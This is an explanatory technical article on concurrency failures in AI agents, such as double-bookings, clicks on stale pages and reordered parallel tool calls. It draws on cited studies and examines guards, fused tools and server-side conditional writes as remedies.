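# Agent failures that depend on the order of concurrent events, and why sequential tests miss them

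## What an interleaving is, and why one-at-a-time tests miss it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by using tools to do things like read files, browse web pages, send messages, and book rooms. It reads something, generates text for a while, and then acts, and other activity goes on in the meantime. Two activities are concurrent when each begins before the other has ended. Designers of operating systems and databases have known for decades that concurrent activities can each be correct and still produce a wrong result together, depending on the order of their steps. Agents have the same problem, and they pause much longer between reading and acting than ordinary programs do.

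The usual way to test an agent is to give it a task, let it run to the end while nothing else happens, and check the result. Some failures cannot appear in such a test, no matter how many times you run it.

### The agent loop

Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) is a first-hand account of how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works. The harness, the software that runs the model, sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and some instructions. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a function that reads or changes something outside the model. After a tool call, the harness runs the function, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes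 the same cycle for Claude Code.

The word "appends" matters here. In Codex the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, because the provider can then reuse the computation it has already done. Even when the working directory changes in the middle of a conversation, Codex leaves the earlier text alone and adds a message about the change. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, who traced Claude Code running two open-weight models, write the growth of the context (everything the model has in front of it) as a formula. In simplified form, with ‖ for "joined end to end":

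context at step i+1 = context at step i ‖ model output at step i ‖ tool results at step i

Nothing on the right-hand side revises what is already there except compaction, in which the harness replaces an overlong context with a shorter version. The shorter version is no more up to date than the original.

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoAgent* that an agent interacts with the outside world only through tool calls. After the agent reads a value, it treats that value as current at every later inference, even if something else has since changed it. It learns of the change only if it reads the value again or the harness sends it a message about the change.

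### Five sources of change

Between an agent's reading and its acting, the change can come from any of these:

- The environment. Web pages load advertisements and refresh prices on their own schedule. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, show an advertisement on the Forbes homepage that appears after the first render and covers part of the area a reader would click, so that an agent's click can land on the advertisement. Browsers offer no standard way to freeze a page while an agent decides.
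- The user. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, constructs a case in which a flight-booking agent reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting the reservation. During those seconds the user moves the trip to 21 June. The agent books the 14th.
- Parallel calls in one turn. A model can request several tool calls in a single response. Anthropic's development kit can run the read-only ones concurrently, and runs those that modify state one after another to avoid conflicts. Other harnesses may choose differently.
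- Other agents. In an example from Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, one coding agent reads a utility file and writes new code that calls a function in it, while a second agent renames that function. Each has done its own job properly and the program no longer runs.
- The agent's own retries. A call seems to have failed, so the harness or the model sends it again, and the original may still go through. Repeating an overwrite does no harm, as Lyu and colleagues point out, but two requests to create an entry create two entries.

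### One room, two agents

The scheduling agent in *ScheduleMe* (2025), a multi-agent calendar assistant, has a prompt requiring it to call a conflict-checking function before every booking, then call a second function to create the event only if the slot is free. This rule is sufficient for a calendar with one user at a time.

Suppose now that two agents following this rule, A and B, want the same room for the same hour on behalf of two different people. Each has two steps: it checks the room, then it acts, which means booking if the check came back free and reporting back to its user otherwise. Suppose also that the booking function does what it is told without looking at the calendar itself. An interleaving is one particular order in which the steps of several concurrent activities happen. Each agent's own steps keep their order, so there are six:

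| Order of steps | What the checks find | Bookings |
|---|---|---|
| A checks, A acts, B checks, B acts | A: free; B: busy | 1 |
| B checks, B acts, A checks, A acts | B: free; A: busy | 1 |
| A checks, B checks, A acts, B acts | both: free | 2 |
| A checks, B checks, B acts, A acts | both: free | 2 |
| B checks, A checks, A acts, B acts | both: free | 2 |
| B checks, A checks, B acts, A acts | both: free | 2 |

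The top two rows are serial orders, in which each activity finishes before the next begins. Both succeed. In the other four, both checks come before either booking, so the room ends up with two bookings even though each agent follows its rule.

The two serial orders give different results, since A gets the room in one and B gets it in the other. That alone is not a failure, because the task doesn't entitle either agent to the room. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (2026) makes the same point about multi-agent simulations: requests for one limited object may each be valid but impossible to grant together, and the order in which the simulator commits them can change who gets access even if the agents' intentions don't change. A fair test of the booking agents accepts either winner and rejects only the double booking.

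In database terms, a run is serializable when its result matches that of some serial order of the same activities. The runs that end with two bookings are not serializable, because neither of the serial orders in the top two rows gives that result.

The obvious repair is to make the check and the booking atomic, which means that they execute as one step that nothing else can come between. If the calendar offers a single call, "book this room if it is free", each agent has one step, two orders remain, and both are serial. Agents may even keep their habit of checking first. All six orders are then possible again, but when A and B have both seen a free room and A's request arrives first, the calendar refuses B's. The steps were interleaved and the result is still the one that "A first, then B" would have given. Serializability asks for no more than that. (For a long recorded run, a graph of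 which activity must come before which can answer the same question.)

### Counting the orders

If one agent makes m calls and another makes n, an interleaving is a choice of which m of the m + n positions belong to the first agent. The number of choices is

C(m + n, m) = (m + n)! / (m! × n!)

With two calls each, this gives the 6 orders above. With five each it gives 252, and with ten each 184,756. Only 2 of the orders are serial in each case. Yuan and colleagues found that most of their configurations averaged between 12 and 62 turns per task, with at least one tool call in each turn. Two agents with 12 calls each have 2,704,156 possible orders, and with 62 calls each they have about 1.5 × 10^36. Three agents with ten calls each have about 5.6 trillion possible orders, of which 6 are serial.

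These totals overstate the work a tester faces, because many orders are equivalent. If two agents read different files, it makes no difference who goes first. Only the relative order of calls that touch the same thing matters. In the booking example, the share of orders that result in a double booking depends heavily on how many calls separate the check from the booking. If two agents make ten calls each, and each checks the room in its fifth call and books it in its sixth, 63,504 of the 184,756 orders result in a double booking, about a third. If each checks in its first call and books in its tenth, every order does except the two serial ones.

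Agents tend to read early and write late. Yuan and colleagues traced agents on data-analysis and software-engineering tasks. In several configurations, reading and exploring made up roughly 60 to 80% of tool calls in the first quarter of a run and almost none in the last quarter.

### Slow inference makes the bad orders likely

Counting the possible orders doesn't show how often each one happens, which depends on timing. The time between checking a condition and acting on it is called the TOCTOU gap, from "time of check to time of use". Two agents double-book the room exactly when their gaps overlap.

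Suppose two agents each start at a random moment within a window of T seconds, independently of each other, and each has a gap of g seconds. The gaps overlap if the two starting moments lie less than g apart. Draw the two moments as a point in a square with sides of length T. The points with no overlap fill two triangles in opposite corners, and the triangles together have the area of a square with sides T − g. So

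probability of overlap = 1 − (1 − g/T)²

For n agents that all want the same room, the chance that at least two of them overlap is 1 − (1 − (n − 1)g/T)ⁿ. With a window of ten minutes (T = 600):

| Gap g | Two agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 s | 0.002% | 0.08% |
| 6.51 s | 2.2% | 64% |
| 20 s | 6.6% | 97% |

Five milliseconds is a plausible gap for conventional code that checks a database and then writes to it. The middle row is a measurement from *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026), which timed an agent on ten tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use. The mean time between the screenshot and the resulting click was 6.51 seconds, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23. Ten tasks with one model is a small sample, but there is little doubt about the order of magnitude. Going from 5 milliseconds to 20 seconds multiplies the risk for two agents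 by nearly four thousand, so a fault that might occur in an office calendar once in several decades would occur about once a week.

The calculation is crude. Real starting times cluster, for instance when one event triggers several agents at once, which raises the risk. The risk is lower when agents mostly work on different things.

Yang and colleagues describe a "temporal asymmetry" in which inference takes seconds to minutes while a tool finishes in milliseconds. Inference did take 71 to 98% of the running time in the traces of Yuan and colleagues, but tool calls can take much longer than milliseconds. *SPORK* (2026), a study of how to speed agents up, found that tools accounted for 16 to 37% of total time on three benchmarks. On the benchmark with the most web browsing, the median tool call took 1.19 seconds and the slowest 5% took 70 seconds or more. Calls that hand part of the work to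 a second agent can last even longer, with a mean of 916 seconds in one configuration that Yuan and colleagues measured.

None of this removes the problem for agents, because a slow tool call between the check and the booking widens the gap just as slow inference does. An agent that reads something at the beginning of a task and relies on it near the end has a gap almost as long as the task. If g is five minutes and the window is still ten minutes, the formula gives a 75% chance that two agents overlap.

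### What counts as an interleaving-dependent failure

An interleaving-dependent failure is one that occurs under some interleavings even though every serial order succeeds. Applying this definition requires holding fixed the starting state, the activities, the rule that decides success, and the way the model responds to a given context. If any of these changes along with the order, the comparison can't show that the order caused the failure.

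The model's response is harder to handle, so Khan assumes that each model call is deterministic. The same input then always yields the same output, and any difference between two runs must come from the order of events. Khan acknowledges that this assumption fits systems that record and replay model outputs, but not a live model, whose answers vary from run to run. With a live model, we have to compare failure rates to see whether the agent fails more often under this interleaving than under any serial order, by more than chance would explain.

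Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Scheduler Is a Hidden Retriever*, show how to separate the effect of delivery order from ordinary variation between runs. They gave a search agent a question and the same six documents in eight different delivery orders, ran each order twice, and let the agent make one search of its own. To isolate the effect of order, they measured how much the retrieved documents differed between runs with different delivery orders and subtracted how much they differed between runs with the same order. When the agent had to decide on its search after only two documents had arrived, the effect was between 11.6 and 23.8 percentage points across eight combinations of model and task. When it waited for all six, the effect was almost zero.

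Their result also shows that the order of events can affect a run without causing a failure. Two runs can retrieve different documents and both answer correctly. On one set of questions, waiting for all six documents raised answer accuracy by 30 points; on another it made no detectable difference. *S-Bus* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents that share data. It defines a "structural race condition" as two agents reading the same version of something and both committing changes based on it, with no fresh read after the first commit. One can tell from the log alone whether this happened, which is a separate question from whether it did any damage.

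A plain reasoning error is easier to distinguish from an order-dependent failure. If an agent reads "busy" and books anyway, it will double-book in a serial order too, so the failure falls outside the definition. In the four bad rows of the room table, by contrast, every agent acts correctly given what it had read.

Being too slow is a third problem, easily confused with the others because it also involves time. Jiang and colleagues test a login code that expires while the agent is still working out what to do. They class this with the other timing vulnerabilities because the code expires between check and use. But if the expiry counts as an event, the agent also fails in the serial order where the code expires before the agent tries to use it, so the failure doesn't depend on interleaving. The fix is a faster agent or a longer deadline. In their ticket case, by contrast, the agent is told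 to buy at $600 or less, and the price jumps from $500 to $700 while it deliberates. If the price jumps before the agent looks, the agent correctly declines. If it jumps after the purchase, the agent was right to buy. The agent buys a $700 ticket only when the price jumps between the look and the purchase, which makes this failure interleaving-dependent.

### Repeating the test does not help

Developers already know that one run of an agent proves little. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends several trials, or attempts, per task because model outputs vary. One measure it describes is pass^k, the probability that all k trials succeed. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time passes three trials in a row about 42% of the time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) repeated a software-engineering benchmark ten times per configuration and found that scores differed even at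 temperature 0, which should in theory make a model's output deterministic.

Repeating a test is useful for measuring how the agent behaves across different samples of the model's output, but it doesn't change the order of events. If the room test runs a thousand times with A first and B afterwards, the agents may word their messages differently or make an extra call, but every run still follows a serial order. A pair of agents that always carries out its steps correctly scores 100% on pass^k for any k, yet double-books the room in all four of the remaining orders. Running many trials in parallel doesn't change this, as long as each trial has its own copy of the calendar.

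Running both agents at the same time on one calendar is an improvement because it makes the bad orders possible, but whether they occur is still left to chance. With the 2.2% chance of overlap from the table above, fifty such runs have about one chance in three of never showing the fault. Testers of ordinary multithreaded programs have had the same problem. *REINS* (2026) notes that stress testing, which relies on huge numbers of repeated runs, has difficulty exposing concurrency bugs, and that tools that control the order themselves have become a leading approach.

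Khan thinks that published catalogues of agent failures largely lack this kind because current benchmarks do not make agents compete for shared state. Misdiagnosis may be a second reason. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) observe in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that when an agent's run fails, developers may be unable to tell whether the cause is a genuine defect, an accident of sampling or a condition in the environment. The natural next step is to rerun the task. If the failure depended on an interleaving, the task passes when nothing else is running, and the developer dismisses the failure as noise.

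## Acting on a check that is no longer true

A single agent can fail in the same way as the two that double-booked the room if something other than the agent can change what it checked, as is the case with web pages, prices and permissions.

### What exactly has to change

The idea of a TOCTOU gap comes from Unix, where a privileged program would check a file by name and then open it by name. Between the two calls, another user could make the name point to a different file. Programmers fixed these races either by opening the file first and checking the open file, so that changing the name could no longer redirect the operation, or by using a single system call that checks and acts in one step.

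Jiang and colleagues give a formal condition for agents that use a browser. Let s_c be the state of the page at check time, s_u its state at use time, and a the action the agent has chosen. Bind(a, s) is the concrete element or value that the action refers to when the page is in state s. The failure occurs when

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

So the page must have changed, and the same action must now refer to something else. A change elsewhere on the page meets only the first condition.

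The late-loading advertisement on the Forbes homepage meets both conditions. The agent clicks the coordinates it chose, but the ad now covers them, so the browser opens the advertiser's page. This happened because Forbes was loading an ad, not because anyone attacked the agent. A person would have seen the overlay and avoided it, but the agent can't see the page between its observation and its click.

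The condition can hold even when an action does no harm, because it concerns only what the action refers to. In the ticket task, which has a limit of $600, a price rise from $500 to $510 changes the value behind "buy", so the condition holds, but the purchase is still fine. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) use a test closer to what the user cares about. They write P(u, s) for the statement that action u is safe in state s, and they call a change invalidating only if it makes P false. P stays true at a price of $510 but becomes false at $700. A guard that reacts to every change, rather than only to invalidating ones, will stop many safe actions.

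### Ten browser agents on pages that change

DynWeb, the benchmark that Jiang and colleagues built, has 14 cases: nine synthetic pages and five real websites. Each pairs an instruction with an oracle, the rule by which the test decides whether the run was correct. The synthetic pages change on a fixed schedule, so that the change lands while the agent is planning. The cases cover three types of change:

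- Layout. A subscription pop-up covers the link to an article, a carousel rotates from advertisement A to advertisement B, or a late-loading ad pushes the wanted item down the page. The carousels on eBay and Amazon supply the real cases.
- Data. A ticket price or an auction bid passes the user's limit, a rising share price drops, or an item sells out. The real cases are Apple's share price on Yahoo Finance, the Bitcoin price on CoinMarketCap and a Google Sheet with several people typing in it.
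- Expiry. A one-time login code or a CAPTCHA runs out before the agent submits it.

The ten agents were open-source systems from GitHub, including Browser-Use, Agent-S and sample agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Seven click on screen coordinates, and the other three specify which page element to act on.

| Type of change | Cases | Failures, seven agents using coordinates | Failures, three agents naming elements |
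|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 5 | 35 of 35 | 0 of 15 |
| Data | 7 | 49 of 49 | 21 of 21 |
| Expiry | 2 | 14 of 14 | 6 of 6 |

Every agent failed on at least two of the three types.

Naming the element works for the same reason as getting hold of the file itself in Unix. Coordinates refer to whatever is there when the click arrives, while a reference to an element in the page's structure follows the element if it moves. If the element has disappeared, the action usually fails, which is better than buying the wrong thing. How the agent reads the page matters less than how it acts. The agent Midscene receives the page's structure but clicks by coordinates, and it failed all five layout cases.

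When the price changes after the agent checks it, the agent still presses the right button, but its reason for pressing it no longer holds. The button is the same element in the same place at $500 and at $700, so pointing at it more precisely can't help. In the synthetic ticket case, the next page doesn't show the new price either, so the agent gets no second chance to notice the change.

If a login code expires before the agent enters it, the action still refers to the same code and the same box, so the failure doesn't fit the Bind condition very well. It is also a problem of speed more than of interleaving, as the earlier discussion of login codes explained. The harm is milder too, because the server rejects the code and no wrong action goes through, although an agent that keeps retrying may loop or lock the user out.

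The rows of complete failure in the table need careful interpretation. The synthetic pages put the change inside the gap on purpose, so the results show what happens when a page changes at the wrong moment, not how often that happens. Some of the real cases are also very strict. On Yahoo Finance, the agent fails if the price it reports differs from the one on the page at that moment. The quote refreshes every few seconds during market hours and the model typically needs 5 to 15 seconds for a step, so an agent could hardly pass, and neither could a person emailing the price. In the Google Sheets case, the risk is a lost update, where a writer that read an older value silently overwrites a newer change. The synthetic cases with an explicit spending limit are better evidence, and all ten agents exceeded the limit.

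### Possible races and actual failures

Agents that call tools instead of clicking have the same gap between one call and the next. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built TOCTOU-Bench to study it. They started from the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, a test environment with a simulated bank, Slack workspace, travel service and office suite. They dropped the tasks about prompt injection (attacks through instructions hidden in what the agent reads) and those with only one tool call, which left 66. They then checked each task's reference solution by hand and labelled the task vulnerable if an earlier call read something that a later call assumed to be unchanged. They found 56 such tasks. The agent ran on GPT-4o, so the study's findings about agent behaviour are early evidence by now, but the 56 labels come from the reference solutions and don't depend on the model.

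Automatic detection did much worse than the hand-labelling. Lilienthal and Hong had GPT-4o judge every ordered pair of tools from the tool descriptions, and a monitor then watched for the pairs marked as risky. The monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable tasks when it ran on the reference solutions and 14% when it ran on the agent's own plans. Tool descriptions don't show what the user wanted or how the plan depends on an earlier reading. The monitor seems to have raised hardly any false alarms, judging by the reported AUC values of 0.62 and 0.57, where guessing scores 0.5. For a yes-or-no detector, AUC is the average of the detection rate and the share of safe tasks the detector leaves alone, so these values require that share to be close to 100%. The study had only about ten safe tasks, so this is weak evidence that false alarms are rare.

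The study has two more headline figures that are easy to confuse. One is a fall in the number of vulnerable plans, from 55 to 53 out of 66, after a model rewrote each user request to discourage checking first and acting later. For example, "check whether the file exists and then open it" became a request to open the file only if it exists at that moment. The agent planned all 66 tasks in both versions, and Lilienthal and Hong labelled the plans by hand. No task that was safe under the original request became vulnerable under the rewritten one.

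The fall from 12% to 8% counts executed runs, with all three of the study's defences switched on (the rewriting, the monitor, and a tool-fusing method discussed below). That is a drop from about eight of the 66 runs to about five. Oddly, 83% of plans contained a possible race but only 12% of runs did, and Lilienthal and Hong don't explain how they judged the runs. The numbers would fit a count by the automatic monitor, since 14% of the 55 plans with a possible race is also about eight. If so, the improvement means that the monitor, which misses most races, flagged about three fewer.

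None of these numbers is a count of failures. No other writer changed the inboxes and calendars during the tests, so this kind of failure couldn't occur. The labels on the 56 tasks show only that each has a gap between the check and the action. They don't show how likely a change is during that gap, which averaged 1.7 seconds, or whether a change would matter. In one flagged task, the agent has to find the Slack channel where Alice asked about a coffee mug and reply that the mug is in the meeting room. Other people may well post in the channel before the agent replies, but only an unusual change would make the reply wrong.

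Zheng and colleagues tested sixteen operations on the database PostgreSQL, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting a role, while a second process changed the data between the read and the write. A script proposed the correct action each time, and they also replayed 3,456 proposals from three small language models. In the scripted tests, an unguarded write did harm in 45.5% of trials when the change came exactly between the read and the write. That percentage reflects the test's design, since five of the eleven conditions contain a harmful change, and every harmful change led to a wrong write.

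In further tests, changes arrived at random times. With sixteen writers each making 20 changes a second, and a gap of 0.3 seconds between the check and the write, unguarded writes did harm in up to 66% of attempts. Few databases see that much traffic on the records an agent is about to change, but most agents take longer than 0.3 seconds to act, which leaves more time for a change to arrive.

### One concurrency bug in 158

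*A Comprehensive Study of Implementation Bugs in Multi-modal Agents* (Li, Bu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,268 bug reports and code changes from the repositories of 34 agents that handle images or sound as well as text, including agents for driving, robotics and operating apps. It identified 158 distinct bugs specific to such agents, and concurrency was the root cause of only one of them.

Their definition covers cases where the environment changes after the agent has taken its snapshot, and cases where the agent takes its next snapshot before the effects of its last action have settled. The second kind is a race with the agent's own action, similar to a person clicking twice on a slow website because the first click hasn't visibly taken effect.

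The count probably understates the problem. Li and colleagues put an agent's failure to handle objects that appear dynamically under "corner cases", and tools that meet an unexpected environment under "error cases", and some of those bugs may be races. Somebody also has to notice a failure and describe it before it can be reported, which is hard when the failure disappears on the next run. And developers may regard acting on a screenshot that is several seconds old as normal agent behavior rather than a bug. Even so, one bug in 158 doesn't support the idea that these races are already a leading cause of the failures that users report.

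Few researchers have studied this problem either. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) sorted 39 papers on the security of agent execution by topic and found two on TOCTOU, the DynWeb and TOCTOU-Bench papers.

### Looking again just before acting

The simplest guard repeats the check just before the agent acts. In the version that Jiang and colleagues built, two browser monitoring functions start recording when the agent observes the page. One records changes to elements, their attributes and their text, and the other records changes in element size. The guard inspects these records immediately before the action. If they are empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the guard cancels it and alerts the user.

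They tried this on OpenAI's sample agent, with ten runs of each of the 14 cases. Without the guard, every case produced the failure. Adding a warning to the agent's prompt that pages can change made no measurable difference, which is unsurprising, since the agent still couldn't see the page while it was planning. With the guard, none of the 140 runs produced the failure, and each step took less than 0.05 seconds of extra time.

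That is a good result, but it measures how many mistakes the agent avoided, not how many tasks it completed. A cancelled purchase scores the same as a correct one, so an agent that never clicked on anything would score as well as one that made every purchase correctly.

The guard also leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds. Browsers have no command that checks the page and clicks in one step, so the two commands go out one after the other, and the monitors themselves report a change slightly after it has happened. Compared with ten seconds of planning, the exposure is about 77 times smaller. Suppose harmful changes arrive at random, one per minute on average. The chance that at least one falls in a gap of g seconds is

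1 − e^(−g/60)

This gives a 15% chance of a hit for a gap of ten seconds and 0.2% for a gap of 0.13 seconds. Over 500 guarded clicks with the shorter gap, the chance of at least one hit is 66%.

Jiang and colleagues also tried to change the page during the remaining 0.13-second gap. They succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials when the page changed at a fixed time and in 3 of 1,000 when it changed at a random time. If planning times were spread evenly over the five-second range they had estimated, an attacker could expect to succeed in at most 26 of 1,000 trials (0.13 seconds divided by 5). Real planning times were probably more scattered, which helps the defender.

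Zheng and colleagues tested the database equivalent, which reads the record again, checks it, and then writes unconditionally. Under random timing, this guard let through harmful writes in at most 0.2% of attempts. When the second process made its change exactly between the new check and the write, the figure was 45.5%, the same as with no guard. Tests that used only random timing would have made the guard look nearly perfect.

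A guard on the agent's side can also check only the agent's copy of the data. If a shop raises a price on its server and the page doesn't refresh, no element on the page changes and the monitors record nothing. *EnvOS* (2026) is a set of tests for this situation, in which a value changes after an application has served it to a browser agent. The tests compare what the agent does when it gets no further information, when it gets a link to the source, and when the application displays the current value directly. Xu's guard for desktop agents has a similar limitation. It takes under 0.1 seconds to compare a new screenshot with the old one before each click, but it missed almost every change that left the screen looking the same.

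The browser guard can also raise false alarms, because any change it records cancels the action. It ignores purely cosmetic changes such as background colours, but an advertisement refreshing in the margin still counts, so an agent on a busy news site might hardly be able to click at all. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but don't measure it. Xu had no false alarms in 30 harmless trials, but a true rate of nearly 10% could still produce that result, and an agent may click a hundred times in one task.

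Zheng and colleagues measured how often guards block safe actions by including changes that leave the planned action safe. A guard that stops writes after any change to the database blocked the action in all of these cases. A version check, which stops a write only if the relevant record has changed since the agent read it, blocked the action in 80% of them.

### Putting the check and the action into one tool

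Lilienthal and Hong's monitor instead detects risky pairs of tool calls and replaces the second call with a fused tool that performs both in quick succession. In the Slack environment, this cut the average time between check and use from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds, because the model no longer reasons between the two calls.

The fused tool, which the paper describes as atomic, is a single step for the model, but other people can still use Slack during those 0.07 seconds unless Slack also treats the two calls as one step.

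The traces in the paper's appendix suggest a more serious problem. In the coffee mug task, the agent had listed the channels, read the messages in four of them and written its reply before the monitor intervened. The monitor then replaced the sending call with a tool that fetches the list of channels and sends the message. This second fetch came too late to influence the reply, which relied on the agent's earlier reading of Alice's question. That reading was as old as before. In this trace, the monitor shortened only the gap between the write and a fetch that the model had not used.

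A tool that combines the check and the action helps if it takes the agent's condition as an input, as "book this room if it is free" does. Its designer then has to know which conditions will matter, and the service behind it has to check the condition and act on it in one atomic step.

### Letting the server enforce the condition

A conditional operation does this. The agent sends its condition along with the action, and the server checks the condition and acts on it in one step. Many services already offer a form of this. Web servers accept an "If-Match" header, the cluster manager Kubernetes has a version field for it, and Amazon's database DynamoDB lets a client attach a condition to a write. A limit order at a stockbroker, which buys only up to a stated price, is the same idea applied to the ticket problem.

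In the PostgreSQL tests, the conditional write included the conditions that made the action safe, for example "mark this snapshot as promoted if it has passed validation and nobody has promoted it yet". Over 3,520 trials, it let through no harmful write and blocked none of the harmless changes. The version check was equally safe, but only 38.1% of its trials ended in a safe, completed task, compared with 74.4% for the conditional write. The conditional write was no slower than an unguarded one, at about 0.2 milliseconds.

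Its weakness is that somebody has to write down the right condition. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their conditions didn't mention, such as an approval that expires after the agent has read it. All five got through in every trial.

Conditions that involve more than one record are harder still. One hazard was deleting a file to which another job had just added a reference. Adding "and no references exist" to the delete command worked if the reference was already in place. If the other job was still adding it, the database could evaluate the condition on a slightly older snapshot, and the file was deleted in all 100 trials. The harmful deletions stopped only when both sides had to lock the file's record first, which added about 0.2 milliseconds. Permissions held in a separate system cause the same problem. When an administrator revoked a permission between the permission check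 and the write, the write still went ahead. Moving the check to the server is therefore enough only if the check and the write are atomic with respect to anything that can make the condition false.

Agents that click through websites mostly can't attach conditions to their clicks. Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers let agents either freeze part of a page during a click or attach a precondition, so that the click fails if the precondition no longer holds. Either would prevent wrong clicks when an overlay appears or a carousel moves after the agent's check. Neither would catch a price that has changed on the shop's server but not on the page, which only the shop can check.

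After any block, the agent has to decide what to do next, and the wording of the refusal strongly affects that decision. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models different notices after a block, in situations where no retry was safe. The models retried 48.2% of the time when the notice mentioned only a changed version and included a possibly outdated copy of the data, but only 1.6% of the time when it named the failed condition and gave the current value.

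## Parallel tool calls that conflict

An agent can also interfere with itself when the harness runs several tool calls from one response at the same time.

### Several calls in one turn

When a Claude model uses tools, its response contains a separate block for each call, with its own identifier. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Parallel tool use* instructs developers to return one result per call, all in the next message. The model therefore writes every call in the batch before it sees any of the results. The developer decides whether the harness starts all the calls at once, runs them one by one in the order the model wrote them, or mixes the two.

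*Concurrency without Model Changes* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports that other providers are no more definite. Some encourage developers to run the calls concurrently but don't specify what should happen if the calls race or only some succeed. Others publish example code that runs the calls in the order they're written but don't guarantee that this order has any meaning.

Agents run tool calls in parallel to save time. Ten one-second web requests then take about one second instead of ten. The gain for the whole task is smaller, because inference takes most of an agent's time. The agents that Yuan and colleagues traced would have been at most about 1.4 times faster even if their tools had been instantaneous.

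### Defaults and switches

Two settings matter here: whether the model may write several calls in one response, and whether the harness runs them concurrently.

Anthropic and OpenAI both let their models make several tool calls in one response by default. Developers can turn this off with `disable_parallel_tool_use` for Anthropic's models and `parallel_tool_calls` for OpenAI's. Setting OpenAI's parameter to false limits the model to one call per request, according to Brian's post on OpenAI's developer forum. Turning off parallel calls requires an extra query to the model for each call that it could have batched.

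Harnesses differ more. The table below draws on the documentation for Strands Agents and OpenHands, Letta's *Parallel Tool Calling*, and LangChain's *ToolNode*, which describes the component that runs tool calls in the LangGraph agent framework. The table relies on a guide by the company Augment Code for Claude's development kit, and on Vaughan's *MCP readOnlyHint in Codex CLI* (2026) for Codex.

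| Harness | How it runs the calls of one turn by default | How to change that |
|---|---|---|
| Strands Agents | All at once | Choose the sequential executor |
| LangGraph's ToolNode | All at once | No setting |
| OpenHands | One at a time | Raise the concurrency limit above 1 |
| Letta | One at a time | Mark individual tools as safe to run in parallel |
| Claude Agent SDK | Read-only tools together, the rest one at a time | Mark a custom tool as read-only |
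| Codex, from version 0.134 | Read-only tools together, the rest one at a time | Mark a tool as read-only, or a whole server as parallel |

OpenHands calls its parallel mode experimental and warns of race conditions between tools that share state. LangGraph users who want tool calls to run one at a time have to implement that themselves. *How to specify sequential tool execution*, a thread on LangChain's forum, includes code that queues the calls from one turn and releases them one by one.

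Anthropic lets developers choose how to run parallel tool calls, except when a model controls a computer or browser and writes several actions in one turn. The harness must then run the actions in order and stop at the first failure, because each click acts on the screen left by the previous one.

### Lost updates

Suppose an account holds 100, and the model makes two calls in one turn, "add 10" and "add 20". Each call reads the balance, adds its amount and writes the sum back.

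| Step | "Add 10" | "Add 20" | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads 100 | | 100 |
| 2 | | reads 100 | 100 |
| 3 | writes 110 | | 110 |
| 4 | | writes 120 | 120 |

The balance should be 130. Both calls report success, and nothing in the agent's context shows that the 10 is missing. As in the room example, there are six possible orders. The two serial orders give 130. Of the other four, two leave 120 and two leave 110, depending on which call writes last.

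The fault is in the tool rather than the model, because "add 10" looks like a single step from outside but takes several inside the tool. If the tool instead used one atomic database operation to increase the balance by 10, the result would be 130 in every order.

If the model had instead read the balance in an earlier turn and now wrote "set the balance to 110" and "set the balance to 120", one of the two changes would be lost whichever call ran first, so this would be a reasoning error rather than an interleaving-dependent failure.

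### Hidden dependencies

Sometimes one call needs what another call in the same turn produces. Strands Agents gives the example of taking a screenshot and emailing it to a friend:

| Step | Screenshot tool | Email tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | starts | starts |
| 2 | | looks for the file, finds none and fails |
| 3 | saves the file | |

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* recommended running all the calls and returning the natural error message if one fails. The model then repeats the failed call in the next turn, by which time the file exists. This works if a missing prerequisite causes an error. But if yesterday's screenshot is still in the same folder under the same name, the email tool sends the old one and reports success.

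Running the calls in the written order fixes the screenshot case, but not every dependency. In *How can I stop a particular tool from being called in parallel*, another thread on LangChain's forum, a developer describes a chatbot that answers questions from a database. One tool fetches the structure of the relevant tables, and the other checks and runs the model's SQL query. GPT-4o mini sometimes called both in the same turn, so it wrote the query before it had seen the table structure. Changing the execution order can't fix this because the query is already written, so the model needs a second turn.

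### Effects in the wrong order

Khan gives a formal definition of what he calls tool-effect reordering. Let io be the sequence of writes in the order the agent issued them, and co the sequence in which they took effect. Reordering has occurred when

|io| ≥ 2, co ≠ io, and co is a permutation of io

All the same writes happen, but in a different order. The definition also covers harmless cases, such as sending two emails to different people in reverse order, so you have to know whether the order mattered to tell whether a reordering did damage.

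Khan reproduced a case in which the order of the calls did matter, using the released version of ToolNode. He asked three models to launch a database and gave them five tools to create the database, run the migrations that set up its tables, load reference data, build a search index, and switch on live traffic. The prompt described the task and the tools but didn't ask for parallel calls.

ToolNode starts all the calls of a turn at once through a standard Python function, `asyncio.gather`. Each call takes effect when it finishes, so the fastest comes first. In a run where switching on traffic was the fastest call, a trace looks like this:

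| | First | Last |
|---|---|---|
| Order the model wrote | create the database | switch on live traffic |
| Order of effects | switch on live traffic | a slower call |

The harness had sent live traffic to a database that did not exist yet. Results varied greatly between models:

| Model | Turns with several calls | Turns with reordered effects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 30 of 30 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 of 30 | 2 |
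| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 60 | 0 |

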